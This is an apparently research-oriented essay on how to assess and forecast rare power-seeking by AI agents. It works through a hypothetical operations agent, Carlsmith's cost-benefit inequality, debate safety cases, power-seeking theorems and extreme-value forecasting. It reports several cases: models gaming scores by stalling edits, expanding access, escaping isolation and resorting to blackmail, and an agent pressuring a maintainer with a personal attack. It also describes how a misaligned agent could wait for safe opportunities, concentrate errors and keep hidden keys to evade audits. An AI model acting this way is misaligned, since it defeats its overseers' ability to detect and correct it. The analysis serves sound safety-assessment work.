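Even without tampering, k should include the time it takes someone to discover the problem. If only a quarterly audit would reveal an extra key, hourly retraining doesn't help, because the training data stays wrong for three months. The agent does 2.5 million tasks in that time, about 250 of them with dangerous inputs. With k = 2.5 million, the limit on loss per decision after ten years is 250 times the most a decision could lose.

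If the agent tries to open a locked folder but fails and sets off an alarm, the company loses almost nothing and gains a useful training example. An average-case standard may therefore be adequate for an agent that sometimes makes such attempts, as long as they can't succeed. Whether they can succeed depends mostly on the locks and alarms around the agent, which an assessor can inspect without knowing anything about the agent's aims.

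### Losing control in many small steps

Christiano also warns that people could lose control even if no single decision matters much. He imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change has to happen in tiny pieces over thousands of days. Such a world would be safe from a sudden seizure of power, but things could still get steadily worse if people couldn't understand what each piece was for.

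A mild case of this happened at Cursor. Part of the model's score depended on the code it wrote. Because it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written, it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user a question. Each question may have looked sensible, and the problem showed only in the falling share of replies that contained edits. Jackson and colleagues write that this share would have dropped steeply if nobody had stepped in.

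The same thing could happen to a society. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that AI could replace people in so much work and decision-making that they lose their influence over the economy and government, even without a sudden takeover or an openly hostile system. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), which criticizes such scenarios, describes the predicted result as an effectively irreversible drift in which institutions stop serving human interests.

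An average-case standard misses this kind of loss if the score for each decision misses it. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) gives a version of Christiano's bound that allows for mistakes in training. The bound is O(ρk√T + ρε′T), where ε′ is the share of cases in which even a well-trained system is wrong. The second term grows in proportion to T, so the bound on loss per decision never falls below about ρε′. If ε′ is 1 percent and ρ is 1, the operations agent may lose a million units over ten years no matter how often the company retrains it. The mistakes may also all be in the same direction.

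A worst-case standard doesn't automatically do better. Suppose the operations agent asks for access to one more folder in every 1,000 tasks, always with a plausible reason, and a busy administrator always agrees. After a year it has 10,000 more folders. Because someone granted each request, the agent has met the standard "never seek power on any input" by the usual definition, but it has far more access than anyone intended. To prevent this, the company would have to limit the total as well, for example by capping the agent's access and making it give up old permissions before it gets new ones.

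### A safety case that accepts some errors

The most detailed attempt to use the low-stakes setting comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body where Buhl and several of her co-authors work. They sketch a safety case for an agent that does AI research inside an AI company. One copy advises staff and can't run code. The other works in a data center with no outside connection. In a typical 12-hour session, it does work that would take a person a week or two. It then sends back a report, and the company resets the data center.

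The company trains the agent through debate. In the version the authors have in mind, one model breaks an answer into smaller claims, another estimates how likely each claim is to be true, and a judge that imitates human judgment settles the disputes. The aim is to make honesty the winning strategy even on questions that are too hard for people to check directly. The safety case has four parts:

- Training has taught the agent to play this game well.
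- An agent that plays well gives correct answers in all but a small share of cases.
- Continued training while the agent is in use keeps its error rate below some limit ε.
- The company can tolerate that error rate.

For the last part, Buhl and colleagues accept an average for how often errors occur but assume that each error is the most harmful one the agent could choose. They then argue that the agent would need some number Z of bad actions to sabotage a piece of research, and that it can't take that many in one run.

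Suppose a run contains 10,000 actions, the error rate is 0.1 percent and sabotage takes 50 bad actions. The average run then has 10 errors, too few for sabotage. But if the error rate is only an average over many runs, one run in five could contain 50 errors and the others none. An agent that wanted to sabotage research would concentrate its errors this way. The company therefore needs the limit to hold within each run, and it needs to stop the agent from coordinating across runs. The reset after each run is meant to help prevent this coordination, though the agent might interfere with the reset.

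The sketch works through only one of three threats, the sabotage of research, and leaves malicious code and escape from the data center to separate arguments. Escape is the clearest case of power-seeking among the three, and OpenAI's models have already broken out of their isolation in internal tests. Nobody yet knows how to show that an agent didn't hold back during training to avoid learning certain behavior. Judges may also share biases that debate doesn't correct. By the sketch's own account, the argument is not strong with current techniques.

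In a high-stakes use, the third and fourth parts fail, because even one error may be unacceptable and retraining afterward comes too late. Holding the debate over several possible actions before the agent carries any of them out would prevent some errors, but the authors don't think it fully solves the problem.

AI research may not be low-stakes, because a report that seems low-stakes when an agent produces it can become high-stakes when somebody relies on it. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, consider agents that help judge whether the next generation of AI is safe. These agents could produce a convincing but wrong assessment without intending sabotage. Scientists usually correct such mistakes when later experiments fail, but here the failed experiment could be the release of a misaligned system. The mistakes may also be correlated. If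 ten independent tests each have a 10 percent chance of wrongly passing a dangerous system, all ten will be wrong one time in 10 billion. If they share one flawed assumption, that could happen one time in ten.

### Questions that place a given use

An assessor can ask the same questions about each kind of task an agent does. The answers below are for two of the operations agent's tasks.

| Question | Restarting a failed web service | Replacing administrators' keys while logging is down |
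|---|---|---|
| What could one decision cost, even if everyone acted well afterward? | A few minutes of lost service | Possibly control of the servers |
| How many tasks will the agent do before someone finds a bad decision and retrains it? | About 1,000, if an alarm goes off | Up to 2.5 million, if only the quarterly audit would reveal it |
| Could the agent then alter its logs, its scores or its training? | No | Yes, with a key of its own |
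| Would the people who score its work recognize the harm? | Yes, because the service stays down | Perhaps not, because the extra key looks like the others |
| Could small actions add up across tasks or copies of the agent? | Hardly | Yes, because each key can help it get the next |

The assessor should also ask whether the company will keep its safeguards in place once staff are busy or have come to trust the agent, and whether someone outside the company will check that it does. If the company skips two quarterly audits in a row, nine months pass between audits instead of three.

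For restarting services, the company can reasonably rely on an average. For replacing keys, it needs a stricter standard, such as one that covers every dangerous input, or it has to change the task. It could postpone all key replacements until logging is back and store the logs on a machine the agent can't write to. An extra key would then trigger an alarm within minutes, and most of the answers in the last column would become more like those in the middle one. The company can make such changes only to tasks it has already recognized as dangerous.

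## Finding the situations in which an agent would seek power

A company that wants to change or forbid dangerous tasks has to find them first. Many people who worry about power-seeking expect the worst acts to come from a few rare situations, which ordinary testing would probably miss. They argue that real opportunities to gain power are rare, and that an agent able to judge its chances will act only on those. If they are right, the agent's good behavior the rest of the time is weak evidence of what it would do with a real opportunity. Cold Takes' *Why would AI aim to defeat humanity* compares this to the risk of a coup, which is also hard to observe beforehand because officers who are planning one behave like everyone else until it happens.

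### When an agent has reason to act

In a February 2025 essay, Carlsmith sets out the conditions for an agent to seek power as part of a plan. The agent must be able to compare plans and carry one out, and at least one plan it considers must involve taking power. It must also care about some outcome in the world, over a long enough period to get the power and use it. An agent with ten minutes to finish a piece of code may not have time to hack into extra computers, even if they would help. Carlsmith expects developers to build agents that roughly meet these conditions, because a good assistant or employee has to meet them too. It is much less clear whether such an agent's incentives would favor taking power.

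Carlsmith's example is an employee who could steal from her company by hacking into its payment system. She thinks she has about a 50 percent chance of getting away with $10 million, but she would then have to live in another country under a false name. Her choice depends on how much she wants the money in those circumstances, how much she minds lying and stealing, how bad it would be to get caught, and how happy she is in her job.

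We can write an agent's choice as an inequality. Let q be the agent's estimate of its chance of success, A the value it places on the power, I its reluctance to do what success requires, F the cost to it of failing, and S the value of just doing its job. It has reason to seek power when

q(A − I) − (1 − q)F > S, or equivalently q > (S + F)/(A − I + F).

Suppose the operations agent has a misaligned aim, with A = 10, I = 2 and S = 1. If it would lose nothing by failing, it should try whenever its chance of success is above 12.5 percent. If it would lose 27, perhaps because the company would retrain it and it could then never achieve its aim, its chance has to be above 80 percent. The table applies both thresholds to the agent's 1,000 dangerous inputs, using made-up chances of success.

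| Dangerous inputs a year | Chance of success | If failure costs nothing | If failure costs 27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 50% | Acts | Waits |
| 90 | 70% | Acts | Waits |
| 10 | 95% | Acts | Acts |

The agent has the same aim in both columns, but it acts on that aim 1,000 times a year in one and 10 times in the other, which greatly changes how much an assessor can learn by watching it. Suppose an assessor initially sees a 50 percent chance that the agent has this aim, watches 100,000 ordinary tasks and would notice any attempt. If the agent acts on every dangerous input, it should make about 10 attempts in those tasks, so seeing none lowers the probability to less than one in 20,000. If it acts only on the best 10 inputs a year, the assessor would see no attempts about 90 percent of the time, so seeing none should lower the probability only to about 47 percent.

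An agent can wait like this without remembering a secret plan from one task to the next. Each copy of the agent can judge whether its own situation is good enough to seek power, and do its job if it isn't. But to use a key that one copy has taken, later copies would have to find it and share that copy's aim.

An agent may also have reason to act soon. If it expects the company to replace it next month, it might never get a better opportunity than today's, even if today's is mediocre. Its best ordinary option then becomes less attractive, which lowers S and therefore the chance of success it needs. An assessor should therefore also examine planned replacements and retraining, even if they don't give the agent any new access.

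### Easy and difficult opportunities

Carlsmith calls power-seeking "easy" when an attempt is highly likely to succeed. As q approaches 1, the failure term in the inequality approaches zero, and the agent has reason to act whenever A − I is greater than S. Threats of punishment therefore do little to deter the agent on the easiest inputs. The company has to rely on what the agent wants and what it is unwilling to do, or make attempts less likely to succeed.

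An agent with many ways to succeed can also avoid the ones it is reluctant to use. If developers have trained the operations agent never to add a key for itself, it might instead leave a departing administrator's key active and use that. Carlsmith notes that classic arguments about AI takeover assume an agent so capable that it can take over the world very easily and in many ways. Such an agent is unlikely to fail and can probably find a method it doesn't mind using, so even a slight preference for power could be enough to motivate a takeover.

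How rare the tempting inputs are also depends on this assumption. Today's agents have few good opportunities partly because people watch them and limit their access. If the operations agent became much better at avoiding detection, the 990 harder opportunities in the table could become easy too, and it would have reason to act on all 1,000. The claim that catastrophic acts come from rare situations therefore fits best when an agent is capable enough to recognize and use a good opportunity, but not to succeed almost anywhere.

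Carlsmith recommends working on both the agent's motives and its options, as societies do with crime. Parents teach children that stealing is wrong, and shops also lock their doors. For the operations agent, moving the logs out of its reach might reduce its chance of success from 95 percent to 50 percent on the 10 best inputs. If it loses 27 when it fails, the agent would no longer have reason to act on any of them, even though its aim hasn't changed.

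### Agents that misjudge their chances

The argument assumes that a misaligned agent can tell good opportunities from bad ones. Suppose the operations agent wrongly sees a good opportunity in one in every 100,000 ordinary tasks. It would make about 100 clumsy attempts a year, ten times as many as its well-chosen ones, and the company would have a good chance of catching it.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) uses similar reasoning to assess Claude Mythos Preview, a model released to a limited group of customers. Anthropic grants that a misaligned model might do nothing suspicious for many months after release because getting caught would be too risky. But it thinks that models up to Claude Opus 4.6, the previous model, were not good enough at hiding their aims to do this across so much use without showing some warning signs. It gives this argument less weight for Mythos Preview because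 the jump in ability was larger than between earlier releases. That seems right, since the argument depends on a weakness that developers may remove as they make models more capable.

A misguided agent can still do a lot of damage. Taylor (2026), in *Misguided power-seeking*, argues that models may acquire a tendency to seek power whether or not it helps them achieve their goals. They may also be excellent at tasks with a clear test of success, such as hacking, but poor at judging whether an action helps a larger plan. Such an agent could successfully break into a power station as the first step of a plan to take over a country, even though the plan had no chance of working.

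Failed plans of this kind could warn people before a more competent agent appeared. But Taylor concludes that they create a period of danger earlier than in the usual scenarios, because some of the steps would succeed. An assessor looking for dangerous situations therefore can't leave out every input on which a sensible agent would expect to fail. For the operations agent, the assessor would also need to check tasks where it could damage something important but couldn't keep control of it.

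One recent incident began with an ordinary setback rather than a rare opportunity. Anthropic (2026) recounts how an autonomous agent submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used software library, and a volunteer maintainer rejected it. The agent then published a personal attack on him to pressure him into changing his mind, an open attempt to gain influence that nobody had given it. Mythos Preview also sometimes expanded its access during training when something blocked its work. Anthropic found no sign of a wider aim and judged that the model was roughly trying to finish the task. An assessor should therefore test common obstacles, such as a refused request or a missing permission, as well as rare opportunities.

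### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Several mathematical theorems describe when power-seeking is the best way to achieve a goal. The best known is by Alexander Turner and colleagues, in *Optimal policies tend to seek power* (2021), which Thorstad reconstructs in detail. Their model has a finite number of states, each with a reward, and an agent that moves between them. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. They define the power of a state s as

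Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s) − R(s)].

Here V*(s) is the total discounted reward the agent would get by acting optimally from s onward, R(s) is the reward for s, and E is the average over the goals the agent might have. Subtracting R(s) excludes the reward for the agent's current state, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. A state therefore has high power if an agent could do well from there under many different goals.

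Suppose an agent can either shut down or move to one of three other states, and then stays where it is forever. There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to these four states. Shutdown gets the highest reward in 6 of them. In the other 18, or three-quarters of the total, the agent does better by avoiding shutdown. If there were 999 other states instead of three, shutdown would be best in only one of every 1,000 assignments.

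Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose the futures available after one action include a relabeled copy of every future available after a second action, and the agent can reach each set of futures only by taking the corresponding action. Then, for any initial assignment of rewards, at least as many ways of rearranging those rewards favor the first action, which keeps more options open, as favor the second.

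In these results, "most" refers to goals, not inputs. In the example, an agent with one of the 18 goals avoids shutdown every time it faces this choice, and an agent with one of the 6 never does. The theorem therefore doesn't give the share of one agent's inputs that would lead it to seek power. To get an agent that waits for a rare opportunity, we have to add something to the environment, such as a person who shuts the agent down if it tries to take power and fails. On most inputs, obeying then keeps more options open than rebelling, so the same reasoning predicts that the agent will behave well on those inputs.

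Thorstad doubts that we can learn much about real agents by counting goals. Suppose we replace the shutdown state in the example with nine states in which the agent only counts sheep, and let it move among them but never leave. Nine of the twelve possible final states are now harmless, so the highest reward falls on a harmless state in three-quarters of cases. If the count were a good guide to behavior, developers could make most agents harmless by adding enough sheep-counting states. But the count is a poor guide if a clever agent would see that nine ways of counting sheep are hardly better than one.

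The count also assumes that the agent could easily have ended up with any rearrangement of rewards. Thorstad, for example, would much rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of options creates many more rearrangements that favor a crime, but it doesn't make Thorstad any more likely to have turned out a criminal. In the 2024 essay *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, Carlsmith borrows a comparison from Ben Garfinkel. Most arrangements of car parts don't make a working car, but that is no reason to think a particular car won't work. Carlsmith leaves open whether developers can select an AI's goals carefully enough for the comparison to hold.

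Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár extended this work in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), which considers what an agent's training implies about its behavior in new situations. Suppose training has determined how the operations agent values everything that can happen on the company's existing servers. Many goals could fit that training but differ in how they value what happens on a competitor's servers, which the agent has never seen. The counting argument then applies again to the values that training left undetermined.

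Thorstad's objection applies here too, because an agent that learns well won't act at random where its training gave little guidance. Even so, this form of the argument seems the most useful to an assessor, because it suggests checking inputs where the agent could gain power and had little guidance from training.

"Power" in these theorems also covers more than access that nobody granted. An operations agent that makes an extra backup of a database, as its instructions allow, keeps more options open without seeking the kind of power that worries the company. Turner and colleagues conjecture that the best strategies would often involve taking resources at others' expense, but Thorstad points out that the theorems don't establish this. An agent could equally use its options to benefit people. Arepo (2026), in *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, objects more broadly that the idea behind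 the theorems is so vague that it may not predict anything. An assessor can avoid much of this dispute by asking about particular cases, such as whether the operations agent would keep a spare key while the logs are down.

### Coherent and context-dependent misalignment

So far we have mostly considered coherent misalignment, in which an agent has the same misaligned aims all the time and chooses when to act on them. Those aims influence most of what the model does, even when its behavior looks good. In context-dependent misalignment, only some inputs, perhaps very rare ones, bring out the misaligned behavior, and the model isn't hiding anything on the others.

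Anthropic describes two ways a model could end up with context-dependent misalignment. First, a model may learn bad behavior from the text it initially trains on, and later training may not remove it in every situation. Anthropic believes this is why some Claude models have resorted to blackmail. Second, many individually harmless training examples may together teach a bad habit. For instance, rewarding long-range planning could in theory lead a model to seek power, even if it only ever earned rewards for harmless results.

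Anthropic considers these problems less severe than coherent misalignment, at least at current levels of ability. It sees no reason to expect the resulting behavior to be strategic, secretive or consistent across situations. If a quirk leads one copy of the operations agent to keep a spare key, the next copy probably has no reason to use the key or hide it, whereas a coherently misaligned agent would have reason to do both.

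Anthropic sees the main risk as inputs that trigger the bad behavior and might also be good opportunities to do harm. It expects this overlap to be rare but possible. How rare depends on whether the two have a common cause. Suppose a quirk affects one task in 100,000, or 100 of the operations agent's tasks a year. If the quirk is unrelated to danger, only one in 10,000 of those tasks will be a dangerous input, which works out to about one a century. But if the quirk appears whenever the logs are missing, all 100 could be dangerous inputs.

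A model could plausibly learn to behave badly in the situations where bad behavior does the most harm. Stories about rogue machines often give the machine a chance to escape after its guards have failed, and a model that learned from such stories might behave badly when it has a similar chance. An assessor could test for this by starting with dangerous inputs and changing details that might trigger the bad behavior, such as how dramatic the instructions sound.

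Bad behavior that needs a rare trigger is also easy to miss in an audit. If an auditor runs 10,000 varied conversations, a behavior that occurs in 1 percent of conversations should appear about 100 times, but one that occurs in one conversation in 100,000 has only about a 10 percent chance of appearing at all. A coherently misaligned model gives the auditor many more chances to notice a problem, though it may use its abilities to hide it. According to Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, Anthropic argued that its assessment would probably have detected coherent misalignment in Mythos Preview. Even if that's right, the assessment gives much less assurance about behavior that depends on an unusual input.

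A rare failure may also become a lasting one. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* considers models that mainly pursue rewards or continued use, and suggests that an ambitious goal might need to arise only once if shared or lasting memory spreads it. For example, one copy of the operations agent might respond to a strange input by writing a note that tells later copies to collect keys. If they read the note and follow it, the misaligned behavior no longer depends on the strange input. Anthropic's reasons for thinking context-dependent misalignment less severe are therefore stronger for agents that start each task fresh than for agents that share their notes.

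A developer can also look for causes of power-seeking in the training process instead of searching for an input that triggers it. Anthropic checked its training environments for goals that reach far beyond the immediate task, and for cases where gaining resources or influence would help a model earn a high reward. No environment scored highly. This is useful evidence against one source of power-seeking, though a separate check for flawed rewards had missed some problems before training began.

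### When catastrophe is the usual result

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives assumptions under which almost any fixed objective that scores only outcomes leads to catastrophe once the agent is capable enough. This conflicts with the rare-situations argument, which implies that a capable agent behaves well most of the time.

One thought experiment compares two humanoid robots. If untrained software moves a robot's joints, it will probably fall over and lie there. A superintelligent robot that maximizes a randomly chosen reward may instead rearrange the world into something people couldn't live in. The second robot is dangerous because it is competent, and it doesn't need a special input to cause this harm. A real designer would choose a much better reward than a random one, so the question is how much better it has to be to prevent this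 outcome.

Marklund and colleagues answer this with a lower bound on the information about people's preferences that a safe objective must contain. In their simplest case, every outcome is either safe or unsafe. Let s be the share of outcomes that are safe, a the chance that a given outcome is attainable, and v the required chance of ending up with a safe one. The number of bits of information must be at least

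(1/a) · [v log₂(v/s) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − s))].

The expression in brackets grows as safe outcomes become rarer. The factor 1/a appears because the designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes the agent will be able to bring about, so the objective has to be correct for many alternatives.

If one outcome in 1,000 is safe, one in a million is attainable and we require safety half the time, the objective needs at least about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which is roughly the text of a long novel. Developers can easily supply that much. If only one outcome in a trillion is attainable, the objective needs at least about 500 gigabytes. Marklund and colleagues expect the real requirement to be prohibitive, since describing even one outcome of a coding agent's work might take terabytes. But the formula measures the information needed to pick out a safe outcome, which can be far less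 than a full description if safe outcomes are fairly common. Nobody has measured how common they are, so it's unclear how worrying the bound is in practice.

The proof also assumes that the agent knows its environment and finds the best strategy for a fixed objective, and that learning whether one outcome is good reveals nothing about the others. The paper relaxes this last assumption by letting groups of similar outcomes share a value, but the groups must still be independent. The paper leaves open how far the result applies to models that developers train for a limited time and then deploy without further changes. Such models may not be maximizing anything when in use. Updating the objective as people observe the agent might also avoid the problem.

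Marklund and colleagues show that catastrophe is the typical result of capable optimization, but only under these assumptions. Their result isn't specifically about power-seeking. In one of their examples, a coding agent for an electricity grid earns rewards for reducing outages and passing simulated tests. It loosens the safety limits that cause protective shutdowns and edits the simulator so that the code still passes. If the company had given it permission to change both, it could cause a blackout without gaining any unauthorized access.

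There is also a proof that, under mild conditions, an agent given some objective with very little information about people's preferences can do better than an uninformed agent, provided its designers limit how strongly it pursues that objective. A weaker agent might do useful work with an objective that would be disastrous in a more capable one. A search for unusual inputs could miss this kind of failure entirely, so the assessor needs to ask how the agent's behavior would change as it gets better at pursuing its objective.

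### How risk aversion changes which inputs are tempting

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AIs to prefer a likely small gain to a less likely large one, and paying them for their work. A misaligned AI would then have something to lose by rebelling. The proposal uses the formula

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw),

where w is the AI's wealth in dollars, u is how much it values that wealth and α measures how risk-averse it is. However rich the AI becomes, u never exceeds 1. With α = 0.01, $394 is already worth about 0.98, so the AI would prefer a 51 percent chance of getting $394 to a 50 percent chance of controlling the universe. An AI whose value rose in proportion to its wealth would want more than half the universe to give up the same gamble. An AI with α = 0.000001 would settle for about $3.94 million.

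Suppose the operations agent has α = 0.01, expects nothing if it seeks power and fails, and believes there is a 90 percent chance that the company will pay it $1,000 for good behavior. It has reason to seek power only if its chance of success is above about 90 percent, however large the prize. In the earlier table, it would not seek power on the 990 inputs with a 50 or 70 percent chance of success, but it still would on the 10 with a 95 percent chance. If the company persuaded it that payment was 97 percent likely, it would not seek power on those 10 either.

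The payment is essential because an agent that expects nothing for good behavior and has nothing more to lose by failing would prefer even a 1 percent chance of success to no chance, however risk-averse it is.

Partial success also makes the assessor's job harder, because the agent then seeks power only rarely, on the inputs where it's most likely to succeed. Forethought acknowledges that an AI almost certain of success would still rebel. It hopes developers can use risk-averse models to help with safety work before AIs that powerful exist.

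An agent that accepts small payments from its company may also accept them from someone else. Redwood Research similarly warns that models seeking rewards or continued use are often easy to satisfy, so other people or misaligned AIs could recruit them. A support ticket that offers the operations agent a more reliable payment than the company's would then be dangerous, even if the agent had no interest in power for itself.

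Developers can also make an agent too risk-averse. Suppose it can cooperate for a 51 percent chance of $394 or steal $10 with a 99 percent chance of success. With α = 0.01 it cooperates, but once α rises above about 0.07 it prefers to steal. Such an agent would be less tempted by a rare chance to take over the company's servers and more tempted by small, safe thefts that it might have the chance to commit every day, such as using idle computing time that nobody checks.

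## Estimating how often rare power-seeking will occur

An assessor who knows where an agent might seek power still has to estimate how often it will. The simplest method is to run the agent on many tasks and count the times it seeks power. This works well for common behavior, but rarer behavior takes more tests to measure.

### What a clean test can show

Suppose the agent seeks power with probability p on each task, independently of the others. The chance of at least one event in N tasks is then

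1 − (1 − p)^N.

If an agent seeks power with probability p on a randomly chosen task, the chance that it does so at least once in N such tasks reaches 95 percent when N is about 3/p. If the agent completes n randomly chosen tasks without seeking power, the assessor can say with 95 percent confidence that p is below about 3/n, because a higher rate would produce that result less than 5 percent of the time. If it seeks power in one of the n tasks, the limit rises to about 4.7/n.

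| What the company wants to show | Clean tests needed | How long the operations agent takes to meet that many in real use |
|---|---|---|
| At most one event in 100,000 tasks | 300,000 tasks | 11 days |
| At most one event in 10 million tasks | 30 million tasks | 3 years |
| At most one event in a billion tasks | 3 billion tasks | 300 years |
| At most one event in 1,000 dangerous inputs | 3,000 dangerous inputs | 3 years |

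If the agent seeks power only on dangerous inputs, the second and last rows both allow one event a year, but the last row requires 10,000 times fewer tests. If the company can build the dangerous inputs itself, it also doesn't have to wait three years.

The same difference appears with Agent B, the version of the operations agent that oversteps on 10 percent of dangerous inputs and on no others. An assessor would need about 300,000 random tasks to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it overstep at least once, but only 29 dangerous inputs. Only about 30 of the random tasks would be dangerous, and Agent B never oversteps on the rest.

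To build those 29 tests, the assessor must already know which tasks are dangerous. That depends on what the agent can do and on facts such as whether the logging service is running. If the agent has found a way to keep access that nobody else has thought of, the tests won't include the inputs that allow it.

The assessor also needs the right mix of dangerous inputs. Suppose all of agent B's oversteps happen when it replaces keys during a logging outage. A random sample of 29 dangerous inputs would probably include some of these cases. If every test instead involves renewing certificates, agent B will pass whether the assessor runs 29 tests or 29,000.

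The assessor also has to recognize power-seeking when it happens. If they notice only half of the hidden keys, they need 59 tests instead of 29. The agent must also behave in the tests as it would in real use, which is doubtful if it can recognize a test.

Even if all 29 tests are clean, they show only that the rate of power-seeking on dangerous inputs is probably below 10 percent, which still allows almost 100 events a year. The misaligned agent that acts only on its 10 best opportunities out of 1,000 would probably pass. An assessor would need to test it on 299 dangerous inputs to have a 95 percent chance of catching it.

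### What engineers learned from aircraft software

Aviation engineers faced the same problem decades ago. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, considers a system that is allowed to fail only once in a billion ten-hour missions. Testers would wait about 10 billion hours of operation on average for the first failure, which would take 1.14 million years with one copy of the system or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

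Engineers can fix faults as they find them and extrapolate from the improvement, but each remaining fault is harder to find than the last. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the probability of failure per input fell from 98 percent after the first repair to 0.08 percent after the sixth. If that trend continued, a system that handles ten inputs a second would be reliable enough after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd fault would take about 340,000 years.

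Butler and Finelli also considered combining several programs, so that one can catch another's mistakes. A company might similarly have a second model monitor the operations agent. Multiplying the two models' failure rates gives the rate at which both fail only if they fail independently, and Butler and Finelli argue that experiments can't establish independence at such low rates.

Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, similarly concludes that the levels of reliability people can justify scientifically are "relatively modest".

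Systems that receive few inputs and are quick to test are an exception. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system with one input a day would need only about 1.3 years of testing if each test took a tenth of a second. The operations agent meets about three dangerous inputs a day, so its input rate is closer to that system's than to an autopilot's. But Butler and Finelli also point out that checking an answer often takes longer than producing it, and this is probably true when the check requires finding a well-hidden key.

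### Forecasting from near misses

Counting events discards information about how risky each task is. If the agent would add a key for itself in one out of 100 attempts at the same task, a single attempt will probably not reveal this, even though the task is clearly risky. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) instead estimates each test input's elicitation probability p(x), the probability that the input produces the behavior, and uses the highest values to forecast what will happen over many more inputs.

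They forecast three quantities for a deployment with n inputs:

- The worst-query risk is the highest p(x) among the n inputs.
- The behavior frequency is the share of inputs for which p(x) is above some threshold, such as 50 percent.
- The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one event if the model responds once to each input. It equals 1 − (1 − p(x₁))(1 − p(x₂))…(1 − p(xₙ)).

The aggregate risk can be high even when the worst-query risk is low. If p(x) is 0.01 percent on each of 10,000 inputs, the chance of at least one event is 63 percent. For an irreversible act, the aggregate risk usually matters most. The worst-query risk matters more if an adversary can find the worst input and keep sending it.

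The forecast itself takes four steps:

1. Estimate p(x) for each test input and convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log p(x)), using natural logarithms.
2. Take the ten highest scores. For each one, work out the share of test inputs that score at least as high, which is 1 in 1,000 for the best of 1,000 inputs.
3. Fit a straight line to these ten points, log(share) = aψ + b.
4. For a deployment with n inputs, set the share to 1/n. The forecast score is ψ = −(log n + b)/a, which converts back to a probability through p = e^(−e^(−ψ)).

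The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in big samples. Under fairly general conditions, those values follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume one of these, the Gumbel distribution, in which the share of inputs above a given score falls by a constant factor each time the score rises by a fixed amount. The score also keeps the forecast between 0 and 100 percent, however far they extend the line.

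Suppose an assessor tests the operations agent on 1,000 dangerous inputs. The fitted line gives a p(x) of 0.1 percent for the worst input in 100 and 1 percent for the worst in 1,000.

| Number of dangerous inputs (n) | −log p | Score (ψ) | Worst-query risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.91 | −1.93 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 (one year) | 4.61 | −1.53 | 1% |
| 10,000 (ten years) | 3.07 | −1.12 | 4.6% |
| 100,000 (ten years at ten companies) | 2.05 | −0.72 | 12.9% |

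Each tenfold increase in n divides −log p by 1.5. If we extend the line until p(x) reaches 50 percent, we estimate that about one input in 47 million is dangerous. The assessor can calculate both figures even if the agent never sought power on its first attempt at any of the 1,000 tests.

### The experiment on misaligned actions

Jones and colleagues tested their method on requests for help with dangerous chemicals and biological substances, and then on misaligned actions. For the second experiment, they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, write 100,000 system prompts, which are standing instructions for a model. The prompts set up assistants with various personalities in fields such as sales and medicine.

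Claude also wrote multiple-choice questions, each with a scenario and two actions. One action showed power-seeking, self-preservation (avoiding being taken offline) or self-exfiltration (moving the model's weights or other important information elsewhere). In one example from Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, the model could either create new policies for an organization or analyze existing ones. The elicitation probability was the probability that the model chose the misaligned answer under a given system prompt.

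The researchers used between 100 and 1,000 system prompts to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They compared their method, which fits a line to the ten highest scores, with a simpler log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the scores.

| Forecast | Average error, line through top ten scores | Average error, log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk, all questions | 0.05 | 0.12 |
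| Worst-query risk, when no test prompt exceeded 50% | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| Behavior frequency, in powers of ten | 1.05 | 4.10 |

The second row matters more than the first, because a developer most needs a forecast when nothing alarming has appeared in testing. With the error of 0.14 in that row, a forecast of 40 percent might correspond to a true value of 54 percent. This is useful, but only a little better than the baseline. The two methods also did about equally well when the researchers combined answers to random groups of ten questions. The new method's advantage is much clearer for behavior frequency, where it was typically off by a factor of about 11, compared with more than 12,000 for the baseline.

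Jones and colleagues acknowledge, however, that multiple-choice answers are not actions. A model that picks the option to create new policies hasn't gained any access, and the choice wouldn't be power-seeking if its employer wanted new policies. A model could also pick the harmless answer every time and still keep a spare access key during a long task.

The paper's forecasts extend at most three orders of magnitude beyond the test set. They also depend on only ten points, so a few unusual test inputs can change the result considerably.

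Another problem is that power-seeking may not increase smoothly from one input to the next. The misaligned agent that waits for its best opportunities might have a p(x) near zero on 990 dangerous inputs and near 100 percent on the other 10. A random sample of 100 dangerous inputs would miss all 10 about 37 percent of the time. The ten highest scores would then all be very low, and the line through them would lead to a forecast that was far too low. The method seems better suited to behavior that gradually becomes more likely as instructions change than to behavior with a sharp trigger.

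### Measuring small probabilities with fewer runs

Forecasting also requires good estimates of p(x), which take many runs when p(x) is small. If p(x) is one in 10,000, an assessor needs tens of thousands of runs on that input alone. Jones and colleagues avoided this in most of their chemical and biological tests by calculating the probability of one particular harmful sentence, but a model can give the same harmful advice in many other words.

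In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) use importance sampling instead. They make an unsafe copy of the model by adding a vector to its activations that makes harmful answers more likely. They then sample answers from this copy and weight each one by the original model's probability of giving it, divided by the copy's probability.

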